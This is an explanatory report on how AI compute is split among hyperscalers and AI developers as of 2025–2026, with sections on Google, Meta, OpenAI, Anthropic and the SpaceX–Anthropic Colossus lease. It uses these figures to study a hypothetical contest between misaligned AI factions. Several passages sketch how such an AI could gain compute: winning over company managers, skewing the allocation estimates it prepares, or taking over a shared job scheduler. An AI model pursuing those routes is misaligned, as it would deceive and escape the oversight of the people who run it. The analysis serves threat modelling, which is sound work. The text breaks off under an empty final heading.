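# How the world's AI compute is divided, and what that means for a contest between rival AI systems

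## What installed AI compute is and what an AI faction would be

AI compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Google, Amazon and China's Huawei design their own, and Google's are called tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies install the chips by the thousand in data centres and use them mainly for training, which builds a model from data, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a long task. The amount of compute an AI system can use limits how many copies of it can run at once, how fast they work and how quickly anyone can train a successor.

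That limit makes the division of compute relevant to AI safety researchers, who worry about misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals other than the ones their developers and users intended. If several such systems competed for power, each would start with the hardware it already ran on or could take, and people would hold some of the rest. No such contest has taken place, but the fleets of real companies can stand in for what the contenders might have. Using them this way implies nothing about whether the models those companies run today are hostile.

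### Counting chips of different strengths

AI chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a misleading measure of compute. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on AI hardware, converts chip counts into a single unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). The unit is based on Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

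The H100's own figure, in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s amount to 2.3 million H100e. The quarterly data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* give similar ratios for other chips:

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 (a reduced version for the Chinese market) | Nvidia | 0.15 |
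| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.33 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.53 |

A million B200s thus do about seventeen times the arithmetic of a million H20s. "8-bit" refers to short, low-precision numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit speed because AI companies now widely use such numbers for inference, and the major labs use them for training too. If a chip can't handle 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead.

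The H100e is a proxy based on chips' specifications on paper. Real work also depends on memory and on how fast chips pass data to one another, and newer hardware has improved more in these respects than in arithmetic. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times, so each H100e became roughly three quarters more productive at that kind of work. Two fleets of equal size in H100e could therefore run very different numbers of agents, and the one with older chips would probably run fewer.

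### How much there is

By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e in total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because a chip usually goes from its maker to a server assembler and then to a data centre, where someone has to install it and connect the power. Epoch AI has no direct count of running chips, so it estimates the number from total sales up to an earlier date. If installation takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, the figure is about 12 million.

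There is little evidence on the delay. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported about three months between delivery and first revenue, and late that year it reported "within weeks". Nvidia may also book a sale before a company like CoreWeave has received the chips, which adds time before delivery. Epoch AI uses 16 million as its reference figure.

So between 4 and 8 million H100e had been sold but were not yet operating. For comparison, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used about 1.7 million in total at that date. Chips in a warehouse cannot run AI, so the operational stock is the right measure of what a contender could use immediately. The sold stock is a better guide to what it could use a few months later.

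Readers will also see an older total of 15 million H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that estimate to 8 January 2026. Epoch AI's data that month still lacked most sales from November and December 2025.

The sold stock roughly tripled during 2025, so buyers added some 13 million H100e that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that quarterly additions were growing about 2.5 times a year. At that pace, buyers would add about 33 million H100e in 2026, bringing the stock to a little above 50 million by the end of the year. The total would be about 47 million if additions only doubled, and 60 million if they tripled. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is a tenth of everything the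 world had bought by the end of 2025. December 2025 remains the most convenient date for comparisons, because Epoch AI has published the world total, the main owners and the main users for it.

### Where the estimates come from

Chipmakers seldom publish how many chips they ship, so Epoch AI estimates shipments from revenue. For Nvidia, it starts with the AI hardware revenue the company reports each quarter, splits it among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated price. An H100 or its upgrade, the H200, cost between $22,000 and $30,000 in 2025, so a billion dollars in sales of these models means about 33,000 to 45,000 chips.

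Epoch AI's estimates have one outside check. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of its successor, Blackwell, excluding China. Epoch AI's method gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. Those errors are reasonable for a calculation based on guesses about prices. The estimates for other makers are less reliable. Those for TPUs depend on Broadcom's revenue and a model of production costs, those for Huawei depend on outside analysts, and Epoch AI has least confidence in its numbers for Amazon.

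The next step is to assign the chips to owners. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated the shares of individual companies, and Epoch AI adjusted some of these estimates after comparing them with what each company reports spending on buildings and equipment. For example, analysts' figures from 2024 put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales at 11%. If that share had held through 2025, a shrinking part of Meta's budget would have gone to Nvidia during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

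Almost every input is uncertain, so Epoch AI gives most of them a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The median result is the headline figure, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the published interval. For chip sales, the top of most intervals is about twice the bottom.

Epoch AI points out that part of the uncertainty in these estimates concerns Nvidia's total sales, and an error there moves the estimates for all Nvidia customers up or down together. The ratio between two Nvidia fleets is therefore better known than the size of either. This advantage does not apply when comparing a fleet of Nvidia chips with a fleet of TPUs, because the errors in their estimates have separate causes.

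The headline figures exclude Nvidia's unsold or undelivered inventory, which stood at $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. Epoch AI also leaves out gaming cards, which some people use for AI, and minor product lines such as Meta's in-house chips. It does not subtract chips that have worn out, though the stock has grown so fast that most of it is less than two years old.

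Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia hardware into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of US export controls. Its database shows these chips as a separate category that users can switch on. Nvidia's revenue already includes the chips, because Nvidia sold them to somebody, but it is uncertain who has them now.

The ownership figures also don't show where the compute is. Epoch AI has since built a database that tracks location, using customs records and domestic production data. Bogaart and colleagues use it to report that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

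### Owner, user, place and law

Who owns a chip, who uses it, where it is and whose law governs it are separate matters, and they often involve different parties. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, holds about 300,000 H100e and belongs to xAI, an AI developer that is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 the rival developer Anthropic agreed to rent the entire site. At Stargate Abilene, in Texas, the building and the chips have different owners. Crusoe and Blue Owl own or share the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the hardware, and OpenAI uses it.

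A chip's owner, its user and the chip itself can also be in three different countries. Oracle, an American company, rents compute to Chinese customers from data centres reportedly outside China. US export controls restrict shipments of advanced chips into China, but Epoch AI notes that they generally permit this kind of rental, subject to limits on end use and checks against sanctions lists. Such rentals fall under both the host country's law and American export rules.

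Each position gives its holder a different kind of control. The user decides what software runs, so an AI system that the user deploys is already running on the machines. The owner can refuse access or end a lease. Staff in the building can cut the electricity. A government can order any of them to act, but the order works only if its law applies to them and they obey.

Published figures need careful reading for the same reason. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the company that rents them out, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts them under the developer that uses them. Adding Microsoft's chips from the first to OpenAI's from the second would count some chips twice.

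### Factions, reach and swing holders

An AI faction is one AI system, or several acting together, with goals that neither its human overseers nor rival AIs share. It could consist of thousands of copies of a single model, or of different models that had agreed to cooperate. Its boundaries need not match those of a company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run outside developers' models on their own machines for paying customers, so copies of one model may be running in the data centres of several competitors.

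A faction's reach is the compute it could use. This would include compute it gets through its developer and through deployment, meaning the machines on which customers already run it. A faction might also gain access to more by persuading people or breaking in. Public data cover developers' machines fairly well and deployment rather poorly. They don't cover what a faction could gain by persuasion or intrusion, which depends on the AI's abilities and the defences it meets. Two factions' reach can overlap, for example when one cloud company hosts both.

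The outside share is the fraction of world AI compute beyond the reach of a given faction:

outside share = 1 − (compute within the faction's reach ÷ world operational compute)

The share outside all factions is the fraction of the world's compute that no faction can reach, so compute that several factions can reach is subtracted only once. Suppose a single faction could use exactly the 1.74 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used in December 2025. The share outside its reach would have been about 89% if the world had 16 million H100e in operation, and about 85% if it had 12 million. Both percentages would be lower if the faction gained more compute through persuasion or hacking.

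A swing holder is a holder of compute whose choice of side would change which faction is ahead. How much compute that takes depends on the size of the lead. Suppose one faction had OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e and another had the 1.58 million that Epoch AI estimates for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at the same date. An uncommitted holder with more than 160,000 H100e, a little over half of Colossus 1, could put the smaller faction ahead by joining it. A holder already in the larger faction would need only a little more than 80,000, because switching would shrink one faction and enlarge the other. The lead would be hard to measure from outside. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI and 1.01 to 2.55 million for DeepMind, so an observer with data of this quality could not be sure which faction was ahead, and would be even less sure which holders were swing holders.

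The idea under examination starts from a near tie like this. Neither AI can count on winning with the compute it has, so compute that belongs to neither is valuable to both. The people who hold that compute might offer each side their machines, or promise to keep them from its rival, in return for restraint or a lasting human say in what happens next. For that to work, humans would need to hold enough compute to change the balance, and to stop the AIs from gaining access to it during the negotiations. Compute would also have to strongly affect the outcome, and the humans would need some reason to expect the winner to keep its word.

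## Google and Meta, which own the machines their AI runs on

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the world's AI compute. These five American companies are called hyperscalers because they run the largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that they held 71% of the total in the fourth quarter of 2025, or about 14 million of the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by then, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the five own only around 60% of Nvidia's chips, measured by computing power. Their overall share is higher because Google and Amazon also design their own chips, and the two companies kept all of those chips until the end of 2025.

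Epoch AI's newsletter gave lower figures for the same trend, a rise from about 60% to about two-thirds. The likely cause is an error that Epoch AI corrected on 15 April 2026. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) explains that Oracle's Nvidia chips had also been counted under unlisted owners, which inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5%. Dividing by a total that is 5% too large turns 71% into 68% and 63% into 60%, close to the newsletter's figures. This explanation isn't certain, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), dated nine days before the correction, already gives a share of over 70%, though Epoch AI may have updated that page later.

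The five companies compete with one another, so their combined share isn't held by a single bloc. Unlike the other three, Google and Meta have in-house laboratories that train leading AI models, mostly on machines the company owns. Microsoft and Amazon also have in-house laboratories, but Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes them as much less advanced. Together, Google and Meta own a little over a third of all the AI compute sold so far.

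### Google's fleet

Google owns more AI compute than any other company. At the end of 2025 it had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Its TPUs accounted for about 3.7 million of this (90% interval 3.1 to 4.5 million) and Nvidia chips for about 1.2 million. Google designs TPUs with Broadcom, and Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 to $13 billion on them in 2025. Google owned every TPU through the end of that year, and other companies could only rent them. In 2026 Anthropic began buying some directly.

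About 3.4 million of the 5 million H100e were installed and running at the end of 2025. Three groups share them. Google Cloud rents machines to outside customers and sells businesses access to AI models. Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models. The rest of the company uses AI for search, maps, translation, self-driving cars and recommender systems, which choose the adverts and videos that each person sees.

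Google has published very little about how it divides its AI compute. Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, has said that around half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, she forecast "just over half" for 2026. It isn't clear whether these are shares of computing power, electricity or spending.

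DeepMind's share is harder to work out, because Google counts the running of Gemini for business customers as part of Cloud. Epoch AI therefore estimates DeepMind's part of each half separately and adds them together:

DeepMind's share = (Cloud's share × DeepMind's part of Cloud) + (internal share × DeepMind's part of internal use)

With Epoch AI's central values, this is (0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57), or 46%. Applied to the running fleet, it gives DeepMind about 1.58 million H100e in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. A year earlier DeepMind had about 420,000, so its compute nearly quadrupled during 2025. The same central values imply roughly this division of the whole fleet:

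| Use of Google's running fleet, December 2025 | Share | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Outside cloud customers, including other developers' models | 33% | 1.1 million |
| Gemini for business customers, through Google Cloud | 18% | 0.6 million |
| DeepMind's research and training, and Gemini for consumers | 29% | 1.0 million |
| Google's other internal uses | 22% | 0.7 million |

The 35% and the 57% are both informed guesses. Epoch AI estimates the Cloud half from the size of competitors. Anthropic sold more AI to businesses than Google did in 2025 and probably used less than a million H100e to run its models, so Gemini for businesses probably used less than that too.

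The best clue to how Google uses the internal half of its compute is Alphabet's reported spending on shared costs, which are mainly AI research. This came to $16.8 billion in 2025, not far below the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. Google also pays much less for each unit of compute than a company that rents Nvidia chips, because it uses its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. DeepMind could therefore have had about a million H100e for research alone.

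The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training work uses roughly 40% of all of Google's compute. Epoch AI points out that this is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's figure. Training happens outside Cloud, so it would fill most of the internal half, and running Gemini for consumers could easily use the rest. That would leave almost nothing for Search and advertising, which earn most of Google's money. Epoch AI concludes that DeepMind's share could be between one-third and two-thirds.

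The estimate also includes the compute that runs Gemini inside products such as Google Search, even if a team outside the laboratory manages it. This broader measure is more useful when considering a hypothetical AI faction made up of copies of Gemini, since copies would be running on those machines too.

### Meta's fleet

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. Nvidia made about 80% of this compute, and AMD, a smaller American chipmaker, made the rest. About 1.7 million were running. Meta divides them between Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI laboratory, and the recommender systems behind Facebook and Instagram.

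Recommender systems support an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year. Epoch AI notes that Meta credits them with much of a 30% rise in time spent watching Instagram videos. Early in 2025, Meta said most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, which includes recommenders, rather than to generative AI.

That statement doesn't show how much Meta spends on AI for its core business, because core spending also covers things unrelated to AI. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Meta's capital spending goes to AI and 51% goes to the core business. The 30% unrelated to AI all belongs to the core business, which leaves 21% of total spending for recommenders, less than a third of the AI budget.

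Other evidence suggests that the laboratory has a large share of Meta's compute. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, about 15% of all its AI compute then. In 2025 it spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and Mark Zuckerberg promised the laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". In mid-2025 some analysts guessed that recommenders used 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, the laboratory got about half of the compute that Meta added in 2025.

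Epoch AI estimates that Meta's laboratory used 52% of Meta's own compute (33 to 81%), or about 890,000 H100e. It adds about 90,000 that Meta may have been renting, for a total of about 1.0 million (0.6 to 1.6 million). This is about four times the estimate for the end of 2024, and DeepMind's compute grew by a similar factor. The total would have put Meta's laboratory behind OpenAI, DeepMind and probably Anthropic, even though Meta owned more compute than any of them used.

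The part of its compute that Meta rents is probably growing. In 2025 Meta reportedly signed deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and the smaller cloud company Nebius that would cost about $7 to $8 billion a year once fully running. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $1.34 per H100e per hour, that would pay for some 600,000 to 680,000 H100e. Meta will also share ownership of Hyperion, a large data centre it is developing, with outside investors. So Meta still owns most of the compute it uses, but less completely than before.

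### What ownership changes

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so the companies that own it could shut their models out. Google owns most of the compute that DeepMind uses. It designs the chips, runs the data centres and trains the models. In Alphabet's *Anat Ashkenazi Morgan Stanley Transcript* (2026), Ashkenazi spoke of "owning that full stack for the most part". Broadcom could stop delivering TPUs, but Google would keep those it had already installed. Meta buys most of its chips from Nvidia and AMD but houses them in its own buildings, so it would also keep its installed chips if deliveries stopped.

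Even Google leases some of its data centres, and it agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026 for $920 million a month. Epoch AI puts these at about 280,000 H100e, equal to 8% of the fleet Google had running at the end of 2025. SpaceX could presumably take them back, but Google would still have far more compute than any developer used at the end of 2025.

Google owns the data centres that run DeepMind's models, so the people who could cut off a model mostly work for the company that built it. This matters if humans hope to bargain with rival AIs by offering or withholding compute. An outside owner such as Oracle could refuse to serve OpenAI's models and still have other customers, whereas Google's managers would be acting against one of their own company's main products. If an AI won those managers over, the only remaining checks would be regulators and any data-centre staff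 willing to disobey.

The AI would also gain compute. Google's running fleet in December 2025 was about 2.2 times the part DeepMind used. If the AI could wait for the chips Google had bought but not yet installed, the ratio would rise to about 3.2. For Meta, the figures are about 1.8 and 2.4, counting rented machines. These ratios depend on how each company divides its compute internally, which is uncertain. If DeepMind used two-thirds of Google's running fleet, gaining the rest would increase the AI's compute by only half, whereas if DeepMind used one-third, the AI's compute would triple. A doubling is a reasonable central guess for both companies.

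OpenAI had an estimated narrow lead over DeepMind in compute at the end of 2025, but an AI with the use of Google's whole running fleet would have had 3.4 million H100e, about twice as much as OpenAI. Google was using 1.8 million of those H100e for purposes other than DeepMind's work. That was more than the entire compute of any single AI developer, so Google's management could have decided a contest between rival AIs by choosing which one got to use it.

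Anthropic, a competitor, was also using some of that compute, because it rents machines from Google. In a contest between a Google model and an Anthropic model, taking those machines back would move their compute from Anthropic's side to Google's.

An AI might be able to get more of its parent company's machines by influencing how the company allocates them, without breaking into anything. Ashkenazi said that Alphabet's finance staff collect requests for compute from every part of the company, estimate what each investment would return, and keep checking whether to reallocate. Alphabet mostly uses TPUs for its own work, so it can move capacity to wherever it is needed, a flexibility Ashkenazi called "incredibly important". An AI that prepared the estimates, or advised the people who read them, could tilt the allocation in its own favour.

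This route is speculative, but companies already give AI systems some of the work around such decisions. In February 2026, Ashkenazi said on Alphabet's earnings call that coding agents wrote about half of the company's code and that its engineers then reviewed it. Ashkenazi's finance department was using agents to manage cash and reconcile invoices.

### What keeps a laboratory apart from its parent's fleet

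The strongest barrier at Google is probably its paying customers, because the company has a strong financial reason to keep their machines running. Google Cloud had $240 billion of contracted work still to deliver at the end of 2025. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported that the division's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year by the third quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, Alphabet's capital spending reached a record $51.4 billion, and the company spent $9.1 billion more cash than it brought in.

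Even now, DeepMind doesn't automatically get priority for Google's compute. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* describes Google's own researchers queueing for what remains after outside sales. It also cites Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who blames an internal market that rations compute by managers' seniority. If DeepMind's staff have trouble getting more compute through official channels, an AI using those channels would too.

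Outside customers would also notice quickly if their machines stopped working, so the roughly 1.1 million H100e that served them would be hard to take in secret. The 0.7 million in other internal use might be easier to take gradually, since no outsider holds a contract for them. Even so, the managers of search and advertising would complain when their services got worse.

Technical separation could matter more than contracts or managers, but Epoch AI's estimates don't measure it. They show how much compute each division uses, not whether software in one part of Google can start work on another part's machines. If a single system assigns jobs across the whole company, an AI that gained control of it could reach most of Google's machines at once. The AI would have to get past each set of defences in turn if customers' machines have separate administrators and passwords.

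Meta's fleet has less protection of this kind. It had no cloud business at the end of 2025, so no outside customers had a claim on its machines, although Epoch AI notes that it may start selling capacity. About 0.8 million H100e ran recommenders and other core services, and only Meta's own decisions kept them there. The large recommenders are transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, so the same hardware would probably suit either. The advertising revenue the recommenders bring in is the main thing protecting their share of the machines.

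All these barriers would work best against an AI acting alone and in secret. They would be much weaker if the parent company's leaders supported the AI, either because it had persuaded them or because they thought they were winning a race. Google could break its contracts and pay damages later, and Meta could accept a few months of worse recommendations. Agreement among a few people at Google would then be enough to give the AI the 1.8 million H100e that the company ran outside DeepMind.

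## OpenAI and Anthropic, which run on rented machines

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a parent company with its own fleet of machines, so both depend on companies that rent machines to them. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic used 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million). Together they used about 2.9 million, which was 18% of the world's operating compute if the total was 16 million H100e, or 24% if it was 12 million.

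### How a power figure becomes a chip count

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its total compute over several years. It gave the totals as electrical power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in late 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. Epoch AI converts these figures into numbers of chips in three steps.

Data-centre companies usually quote IT power, the peak draw of the chips, servers and networking. Facility power also includes cooling and other overheads, and is 1.1 to 1.7 times as large. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's gigawatt figure refers to IT power. After allowing for rounding and other errors, Epoch's median estimate of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 is 1,950 megawatts (MW).

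Epoch AI then estimates which chips used that power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so older chips stay in its fleet as new ones arrive. Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales about a quarter earlier, to allow time for installation. Suppose Nvidia sold a million H100s that draw 1,500 watts each and a million A100s that draw 1,000 watts each. The H100s would account for 60% of the power, so Epoch AI would assign them 60 MW of a 100 MW addition.

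The last step turns each chip model's power into compute:

H100e = (power assigned to the model ÷ power per chip) × H100e per chip

An H100 needs about 1,450 watts once its share of the server and network is included, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e. This is why OpenAI's compute grew faster than its power:

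| End of year | Power OpenAI disclosed | Estimated compute | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 0.10 million H100e | about 500 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 0.38 million H100e | about 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million H100e | about 920 |

Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which at the prices of the time implies about 1.64 million H100e by December. The two methods use different evidence and agree within 6%. The largest remaining doubt is whether OpenAI's power figures refer to facility power. If they do, OpenAI had only a little over a million H100e.

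Anthropic has published no such series. The main evidence of its power capacity is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a reason to make a competitor look small, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW, with a median of 1,377 MW. About half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 750 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, which provide about 980. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e at the median power estimate.

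Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, which suggests a smaller fleet than the memo's figure of about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. But Anthropic may have added most of its machines late in the year, and its chips may also have been cheaper.

Evidence from individual sites supports the higher figure. Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, held about 200,000 H100e and probably served Anthropic too. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so a total above a million is plausible.

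### The landlords

OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025, and has since added Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceX.

Epoch AI's ownership estimates imply that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned roughly 6.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI compute sold by then. That is the five hyperscalers' 14.2 million minus Google's 5.0 million and Meta's 2.3 million. If the three companies' chips went into service at the same rate as everyone else's, about 5.5 million H100e were running, or 4.1 million if installation took two quarters.

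The 6.9 million is harder to divide among the three companies. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, equal to about 0.9 million H100e, but it also owns many Nvidia chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2.9 million H100e, some of which Google and CoreWeave supplied. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle therefore had at least 2.6 million H100e running for other customers and for themselves, or at least 1.2 million assuming the longer installation delay. A cloud provider that sided with either company could give it a lot more compute, and a hostile provider could take a lot away.

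OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly rent from the same cloud companies. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026, and Anthropic now rents from Microsoft. In a contest between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could each favour one customer over the other and potentially swing the outcome.

### What an owner can do to a tenant

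An owner can refuse to supply more machines, reassign the ones it already supplies, or switch them off. Refusal alone would quickly set a developer back because the market is growing so fast. OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled during 2025, so nearly four-fifths of the compute it used that December had been added within the year. If its suppliers had refused it more machines from January on, it would have finished 2025 with less compute than any other leading American developer.

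If the owner reassigns rented machines to the tenant's rival, the tenant loses compute and the rival gains it. Anthropic treats this as a business risk in its S-1, the prospectus that American companies file before selling shares to the public, which it published in October 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports the company's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft need compute for their own AI products and could "prioritize their own compute needs". All three also invest in Anthropic and buy its models, so they would lose something by harming it.

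Long contracts make such moves expensive. They typically run five years, according to SemiAnalysis. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, and owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic can end each deal if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a newsletter's tally of signed contracts. An owner who withdrew the machines would therefore risk losing tens of billions of dollars in future rent, and probably risk a lawsuit.

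Oracle is probably the most exposed to OpenAI. By AIStockWire's count, it has about $300 billion in contracts for AI compute, all from OpenAI. Microsoft's total is similar, with $250 billion of it from OpenAI, but Microsoft has other large businesses. CoreWeave earned about 20% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 from a customer that Epoch AI identifies as almost certainly OpenAI. Even if these companies thought OpenAI's models were dangerous, cutting it off would hurt them financially.

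A shortage of compute weakens this restraint, because an owner can find a new tenant more easily. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year. But few customers could take over a contract as large as OpenAI's with Oracle.

Project Rainier is a dedicated site, so Amazon could switch it off without disturbing other customers, which makes a shutdown simpler than it would be in a shared data centre. Giving the machines to somebody else would be harder, because software written for Nvidia chips needs adapting before it can run on Rainier's Trainium chips. OpenAI ran almost entirely on Nvidia chips in 2025, so it could not have put Rainier to full use immediately. A block of compute is therefore more useful to a faction whose software already runs on its chips.

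If the Mississippi site also served only Anthropic, Amazon could have removed about 670,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or 56% of Anthropic's estimated total, by switching off two campuses. The rest would have kept running elsewhere. Anthropic has built software that assigns its work to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips across several clouds, which it says took "years of significant investment". One supplier could badly slow a company set up this way, but stopping it would take several suppliers acting together, and some of them compete with one another.

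### The Colossus lease

In 2026 a large block of compute passed from one AI developer to a direct competitor. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had bought his AI developer, xAI, in February. The combined AI laboratory, SpaceXAI, makes the Grok models and does most of its work at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that it used 635,000 H100e in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 587,000 to 787,000. This estimate is firmer than those for the other laboratories because company statements give the number of chips at each site. The main uncertainty is whether any of Colossus 2's second phase was already running. Epoch AI has also published a figure of 615,000, which is the total if none of it was.

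Colossus 1 contains about 200,000 Nvidia Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwells. Epoch AI estimates their combined capacity at 276,000 H100e, which it elsewhere rounds to 300,000. SpaceX had more of this capacity than it could use well. Fortune (2026) quoted an estimate that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion and was short of compute.

*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had also struggled with mismatched chips and slow connections when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Anthropic, which already ran its models on several kinds of chip at separate sites, was better placed to use Colossus 1.

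Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported that Anthropic announced on 6 May that it would take all of Colossus 1's capacity and have it online within the month. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), citing SpaceX's share-offering papers, reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, until May 2029. By then the deal also covered part of Colossus 2.

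Either company could end the lease on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Musk as writing that the short term was "our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX told the American securities regulator that if the lease ended, it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models. So SpaceX had given up the compute temporarily but could lawfully take it back within months.

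SpaceX's final prospectus, in June, put the whole lease at about 325,000 GPUs. Colossus 1 accounts for about 230,000 of them, which leaves some 95,000 in Colossus 2. If those are Blackwells, they add about 240,000 H100e. Applied to the December 2025 estimates, with everything else held still, the lease moves the totals like this:

| Millions of H100e | December 2025 | After moving Colossus 1 | After adding the Colossus 2 part |
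|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | about 1.5 | about 1.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | about 0.35 | about 0.1 |

Moving Colossus 1 alone doubles the gap between Anthropic and SpaceXAI, from about 0.55 million H100e to more than 1.1 million. The full lease brings Anthropic so close to OpenAI's December total that the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. This shift took an agreement between two companies and no new chips, and Anthropic expected to be using the machines within weeks.

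Everyone was adding compute at the same time. By mid-2026 the two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100e. Subtracting Colossus 1 leaves 1.1 million, and also subtracting the rented part of Colossus 2 leaves about 0.9 million. SpaceXAI therefore probably had more compute after the lease than it had in December, though the lease reduced its compute relative to Anthropic's.

### SpaceX's later leases

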